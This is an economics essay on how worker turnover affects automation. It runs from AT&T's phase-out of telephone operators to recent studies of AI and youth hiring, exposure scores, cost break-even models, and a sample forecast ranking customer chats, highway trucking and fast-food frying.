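According to ETHW, unions accused AT&T of deliberately creating "technological unemployment", and AT&T replied that normal departures accounted for most of the lost operator jobs. The dispute seems to date mainly from after the late 1940s, when AT&T had more than 350,000 operators.

The arithmetic makes AT&T's defense plausible. At 40% annual turnover, an exchange that stopped hiring would lose 78% of its operators in three years (1 − 0.6³ = 0.78). AT&T expected dial switching to eliminate up to 80% of operators in large cities, and it usually had two or three years to prepare. But the final switch to dial took only a few minutes, and the exchange needed almost all its operators until then, so it could let its workforce shrink gradually only if it used temporary workers or borrowed operators from elsewhere.

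Feigenbaum and Gross traced individual operators between 1920 and 1940. Because census records don't show when a woman changed her name on marriage, they used family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census entries to follow about 27,000 operators for a decade. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial with operators in cities that didn't, and both groups with similar working women from the same neighborhoods.

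Most operators would have left anyway. In cities that kept manual switching, only about a quarter were still telephone company operators ten years later. Dial service reduced that share by about eight percentage points, or a third. So normal departures covered most of the job losses over a decade, but many women who would have stayed lost their jobs.

Operators over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to have any job ten years later if their city had switched to dial. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Few displaced operators found other work at the telephone company or at private switchboards, and those who kept working were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs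 in other industries, but many had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

High turnover across the occupation therefore hid a group of workers with stable careers. A company reporting average turnover of 40% could truthfully say that most of its workers would soon have left, even if automation seriously harmed those who had planned to stay.

The jobs also disappeared for women who hadn't started work yet. After a city switched to dial, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Operators made up only about 2% of this group's employment at any one time in the cities studied, but turnover was high, so Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automation may have closed off an entry-level job for 10% to 15% of women in the most affected generations.

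Those later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others went into lower-paying work such as serving food. Wage records from the period are limited, but they don't show a large fall in young women's pay. The recovery was weaker when other employers had less use for these workers, as in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. People who miss out on an automated job can do well, depending on what other employers are offering at the time.

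Automation also changed who did the remaining work. Between 1920 and 1940, the share of telephone company operators aged 16 to 25 fell from 69% to 28%, and the share who were married rose from 12% to 40%. Long-distance and emergency calls required more experience, so the occupation became less of a first job and more of a career. Turnover probably fell, so a researcher who measured turnover only in 1940 might have concluded that AT&T had automated a stable occupation.

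### Are employers hiring fewer young people because of AI?

If companies use attrition to reduce jobs that AI can do, the effect should appear in hiring before it appears in layoffs. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) found this pattern in records covering 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. Firms counted as AI adopters if they had advertised for people to build AI into their operations. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment did not. The fall came from slower hiring rather than a rise in separations.

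*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll data to compare occupations instead of firms. By mid-2025, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed jobs, even after controlling for company-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held up. The exposed jobs included customer service, which has high turnover, but also software development, which is less known for it.

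Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at the AI company Anthropic, found weaker evidence in *Labor market impacts of AI*. The rate at which young Americans started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% since 2022, but the result was barely statistically significant. Unemployment hadn't clearly risen among workers in those occupations. These findings are consistent with attrition, but a general slowdown in hiring could also explain them.

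Other studies find little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than about 1% up to 2024. But their study mainly follows people who already have jobs, so it may miss harm to people who were never hired. Yale's Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), looked at the whole US workforce and found no discernible disruption in the mix of occupations almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. A problem confined to young workers in a few occupations could be too small to notice in data that broad.

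Falling turnover is another possible reason for the drop in hiring of young people. Americans have quit their jobs less often since 2022, so employers have had fewer jobs to refill. This hurts people looking for a first job even if no employer automates anything. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom also reduced demand for some of the same workers. Comparing jobs exposed to automation with other jobs removes causes that affect both equally, but software companies may have been especially sensitive to interest rates.

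How much harm attrition prevents also depends on the speed of adoption. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can retrain only a limited number of displaced workers at a time. If AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use, 8% of displaced workers leave the labor force for good. If it takes 4.4 years, 26% do, because more workers are waiting to retrain and some give up.

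Automation displaces at most 2.6% of the workforce a year in the slower case and about 8.7% in the faster one, since the peak rises in proportion to speed. Americans quit their jobs at a rate of about 24% a year, so departures could cover even the faster peak if they happened in the jobs AI was taking over. But most people who quit need another job, and each post an employer leaves empty is one fewer for them to move into. Attrition can therefore spare one worker a layoff but make someone else search longer for a job, often a person who has never had one and so isn't counted as displaced.

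## How much should turnover count in a forecast of what is automated next?

Turnover works best as a tiebreaker between two jobs that machines can already do at close to the cost of a worker. It usually moves the date when a machine becomes worth buying by less than a year. The worker's wage, how fast the machine gets cheaper, and above all whether the machine can do the work usually matter more.

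### The conditions for adoption

An employer puts a machine into ordinary use only after it meets several conditions, roughly in this order:

1. Existing technology can do the task at acceptable quality.
2. The machine costs less than the people it would replace.
3. Laws, regulators and any union contract allow it.
4. The employer can pay for it up front.
5. The employer has changed the surrounding work so that the machine fits in.

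Turnover acts mainly on the second condition, because it makes workers more expensive to employ. A higher quit rate doesn't make a robot better at gripping wet plates or a regulator more likely to approve driverless trucks.

The later conditions can delay a task's automation for years after a machine could do it. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies. A language model could in theory do this much faster than a person, but they hadn't seen anyone use Anthropic's model, Claude, for it. They suggest that legal limits and the need for particular software or human checks can keep use below what is possible.

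Turnover also has some effect on the other conditions. It can spare an employer layoffs, which may reduce opposition to a machine, but losing experienced people makes reorganizing harder. Because these effects work against each other, a reasonable starting assumption is that turnover brings adoption forward by no more than it brings forward the date when the machine becomes cheaper than workers.

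### How many months is turnover worth?

Suppose a machine's yearly cost is M today and falls by a share f each year. It will match the yearly cost of labor, L, after

t = ln(M ÷ L) ÷ −ln(1 − f) years

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which each replacement costs $3,000, and assumes that the machine costs $80,000 a year today.

| Wage | Yearly turnover | Labor cost per post | Break-even if machine costs fall 20% a year | If they fall 5% a year |
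|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 30% | $40,900 | 3.0 years | 13.1 years |
| $40,000 | 100% | $43,000 | 2.8 years | 12.1 years |
| $60,000 | 30% | $60,900 | 1.2 years | 5.3 years |

If the machine's cost falls 20% a year, raising turnover from 30% to 100% brings the break-even date forward by less than three months, while raising the wage from $40,000 to $60,000 brings it forward by about 1.8 years. If the cost falls only 5% a year, the same rise in turnover brings the date forward by about a year, and the higher wage brings it forward by nearly eight. These shifts would be the same for a machine that cost $200,000 today, because they depend only on the ratio of the two labor costs being compared and on how fast the machine gets cheaper.

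Turnover matters more if each departure is expensive. At the loss of $50 a day used earlier, leaving a post empty for two months doubles the cost of a departure, and long training can add much more.

| Cost of each departure | Time gained from 100% turnover instead of 30%, if machine costs fall 20% a year | If they fall 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 3 months | 1 year |
| $6,000 | 5 months | 1.9 years |
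| $12,000 | 9 months | 3.4 years |

So a forecaster should take turnover seriously when a job requires long training, hiring is slow, and the price of the machine that could do the work hardly changes. Robots are more likely than software to have such stable prices, because much of their cost is installation and engineering. Even for AI, not every cost falls quickly. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) assume that computing gets 22% cheaper each year but expect data and engineering costs to fall less predictably. The costs that fall slowest then make up a growing share of the total.

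### Exposure scores

Many forecasts of AI's effects start from exposure, an estimate of how much of a job AI could do or speed up. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. If a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two score 1, six score 0.5 and two score 0, its exposure is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5. It would be 0.2 if the tasks that need extra software scored 0, and 0.8 if they scored 1.

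These scores have done fairly well at identifying where young people would find fewer jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended their payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

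The scores were much worse at predicting job losses in general. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% overall. The result for young workers is also partly uncertain. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 after accounting for how many workers in each occupation went to college, and the two groups were already on different paths before ChatGPT. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations, and calls the evidence so far inconclusive.

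Older scores have a weak record too. In research first circulated in 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerization. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) found a correlation of only 0.26 between their risk scores and job losses through 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, the occupation it lists as most at risk, grew by 16.4%. The scores did better in *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), which found that occupations with high or moderate risk scores had weaker employment between 2019 and 2024 than those with low scores.

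Exposure scores predict unemployment risk better in combination than alone. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared a set of these scores with US unemployment claims from 2010 to 2020. The scores from the best single study explained 10.7% of the variation in the risk of claiming benefits, while all the scores together explained 29.1%. A robot exposure score was the most closely related to states' job separation rates, though it explained little by itself. The exposure scores may therefore already contain some of the information that turnover could add to a forecast.

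The scores also depend on the scorer. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Yin and colleagues had three newer AI models apply the rules from *GPTs are GPTs*. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 across the models. They disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix thinking with physical work, which would include many restaurant and warehouse jobs.

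Turnover and exposure tend to rank jobs in opposite orders. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) found that in models published since 2020, exposure rises with salary, while turnover is usually highest in low-paid work. Averaging the two rankings would mostly cancel out the information in both.

### Data on actual use

A forecaster can also look at which tasks people already give to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory combined Eloundou's scores with records of how people use Claude at work. They gave full weight to tasks that Claude did by itself and half weight to tasks where it assisted. Computer programmers came first, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Cooks, dishwashers and bartenders scored zero, although a ranking by turnover would have put cooks well ahead of programmers.

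Data on AI use seem to predict employment better when they separate automation from assistance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that job growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automated use was one standard deviation higher. They found no such difference for use that assisted workers. Broady and colleagues found that jobs and pay had grown in occupations where Microsoft's Copilot assistant was most applicable, possibly because their measure of applicability includes both kinds of use.

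The government's forecast of job growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of coverage in Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, while Eloundou's scores alone have no such relationship with it. But agreement with another forecast is weak support for the measure. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that official forecasts have added little beyond what extending past trends would predict, and they found no clear rise in unemployment in the jobs with the most coverage.

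Usage data also reflect who uses a particular product. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared 11 measures and found a similar link between AI exposure and official job forecasts, but the link shrank by almost half after the data were reweighted to match the US workforce. Exposure scores aren't a good substitute for usage data either. Across 333 occupations, *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.28 between a corrected exposure score and the share of workers who said they used AI.

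The main weakness of usage data for forecasting is that they show only where adoption has already begun. They are more useful for predicting which jobs will see more automation next year than for predicting which jobs will be automated for the first time.

### Cost tests

Cost tests come closest to an employer's decision to automate. Svanberg and colleagues applied one to computer vision, software that recognizes things in images. They identified 420 visual tasks and asked people familiar with each how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of a system that accurate and compared it with the pay for the time workers spend on the task.

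The study's example is a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. In the study's main estimates, a custom system costs $1.77 million to engineer and $243,000 a year to maintain. If turnover among the bakers rose from 30% to 100%, at $3,000 per replacement, the bakery would spend $10,500 more a year on replacements. The 6% share for ingredient checks is $630, and the bakery would save that only if the machine allowed it to employ fewer bakers. Turnover therefore counts for less when a machine takes over a small part of many jobs.

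Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of the pay for visual tasks was worth automating at the time. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) revised the model to let employers automate part of a task, and put the share at about 11%. That figure rose to 97% if all the companies in an industry could use one system. No plausible change in turnover has an effect that large, so a forecaster should ask whether an employer can rent access to a shared system or has to pay for its own.

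These tests have a limited record. Svanberg and colleagues' measures explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk from 2010 to 2020, barely more than the best exposure scores. Svanberg and colleagues also projected that if system costs halved every year, tasks accounting for half of the pay for visual tasks would be worth automating by 2026. Neither study compares its predictions with what companies have installed since. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and few of them could afford to build their own system, which suggests that businesses usually rent it.

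*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if available technology can take over or reorganize a good part of it with sufficient quality and reliability and at an acceptable cost. It also separates AI from robotics and ordinary software, which matters for jobs such as packing and cooking that a language model can't do alone.

### Will computer-based work come first?

Many people argue that AI will automate work done on computers before physical work. A program is cheap to copy and can learn from the records that office work leaves, while every robot has to be built, delivered and installed.

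AI is very quickly becoming able to do computer-based work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Lund and colleagues report that the best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably when the index came out in 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A forecaster relying on turnover would have had no reason to expect this increase.

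The zero score for cooks is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems, because it comes from records of chatbot use. Cooks would score zero even if robots did all the frying. Factories had welding robots decades before offices had useful AI, so how predictable the work is seems to matter at least as much as whether it is physical.

Forecasts that include other kinds of automation give a more mixed order. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey Global Institute report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that the jobs in decline over the next decade will be mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transportation and logistics. It estimates that 6 million to 16 million US workers may need to change occupations, depending on how quickly automation is adopted and how that affects demand for labor.

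Robots have improved at the things Frey and Osborne thought would hold them back, such as working in cluttered spaces, handling odd shapes and recovering from mistakes. Broady and colleagues describe how Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute, uses a single AI model to walk, grasp objects and recover when it drops one, without separate training for each task. This makes it less certain that physical work will be automated long after office work, but a demonstration is evidence only about the first condition for adoption.

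Turnover could become more useful to forecasters if the same kind of robot becomes good enough to do many physical jobs. Today, many of these jobs differ in how feasible they are to automate. If one kind of robot could cook, clean and pack, its price would be similar for all three jobs, and differences in labor costs would have more influence on which was automated first. Wages would still matter most, but many of these jobs pay about the same and differ more in how often people leave.

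### Ranking three tasks

A forecaster can combine all this in five steps:

1. Choose specific tasks in a specific country, and decide how much automation counts.
2. Ask whether a machine can do each task today. If not, estimate when it might.
3. Use the cost rule, including turnover, to estimate when the machine becomes cheaper than people.
4. Add time for permission, finance and reorganization.
5. Change the turnover, wages and waiting times to see whether the order changes.

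We can forecast when machines will do a tenth of each of three tasks in the US: routine customer service chats, long-haul highway driving and frying in fast-food restaurants. Machines can already do all three in at least some places, so the next factor to consider is cost. We assume that truck-driving systems and fry robots get 10% cheaper each year.

AI resolves a simple chat for about a dollar, while a chat with a person costs more than five dollars. Companies should be able to connect AI to their account systems within another year, if they haven't reached a tenth already.

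If terminals, inspections and local drivers add 35 cents a mile to the earlier comparison for trucks, the cost of the driving system at a carrier with 90% turnover has to fall from 85 cents a mile to 78.5, which takes about nine months. Building the trucks, getting routes approved and satisfying regulators take another five years.

The fry robot rents for $36,000 a year and saves about four hours of work a day. At a $15 wage and 110% turnover, that work costs about $24,700 a year, so the rent has to fall by nearly a third to match it, which takes about 3.6 years. The forecast allows another four years for restaurants to find the money and rearrange their kitchens. The waiting times for all three tasks are guesses.

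| Task | Yearly turnover | Machine cheaper than people | Machines do a tenth of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine customer chats | about 50% | already | by the end of 2027 |
| Long-haul highway driving | about 90% | late 2027 | late 2032 |
| Frying in fast-food restaurants | about 110% | mid-2030 | mid-2034 |

Turnover alone would give the opposite order. Doubling turnover at the restaurants would bring frying forward by a year, to mid-2033, and cutting driver turnover to 15% would delay highway driving to early 2034. Neither change alone would put frying ahead of driving, but both together would. Raising restaurant wages from $15 to $20 would alone put frying first, by bringing it forward to early 2032. So would two more years of delay for the trucks.

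A forecaster should move driving down this ranking if a serious crash leads states to restrict driverless trucks, or if Aurora falls far short of the 200 trucks it planned to have by the end of 2026. Frying should move up if restaurant chains place repeat orders after their trials, or if a robot can do enough other kitchen tasks to replace someone for a whole shift. Customer chats would probably stay first unless the law required companies to use people, or customers kept calling back about problems that the AI had supposedly solved.

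A rise in quits should move a task up the list mainly if jobs also stay empty longer or replacements become more expensive to train. A fall in turnover is harder to interpret, because it could mean automation has already begun. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since 2022, separation rates among young workers had fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. A forecaster who took that fall as a sign that the most exposed jobs were safe would have moved them down the list just as employers were hiring fewer young people for them.
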